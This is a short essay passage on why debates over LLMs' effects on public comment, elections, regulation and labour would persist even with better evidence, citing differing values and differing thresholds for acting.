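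Better evidence wouldn't settle every disagreement, because people also value different things. If everyone agreed that LLMs had doubled the number of people who comment on new rules and halved the chance that an official reads any particular comment, someone who cares most about equal voice might welcome the change, while someone who cares most about well-informed decisions might regret it. People could also agree on how many votes a chatbot's errors had prevented and still disagree about whether that was as serious as a cyberattack costing $1 billion. Some people would also prefer an imperfect rule from elected lawmakers to a better one from a company.

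The two sides also disagree about how much evidence anyone should need before acting, and this disagreement matters most for labour. If governments wait for proof that workers have lost their political leverage, those workers may no longer have enough of it to demand a remedy. But if governments slow automation because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong, people could miss out on cheaper services and higher incomes, and those who would have gained most might never know they had lost anything.
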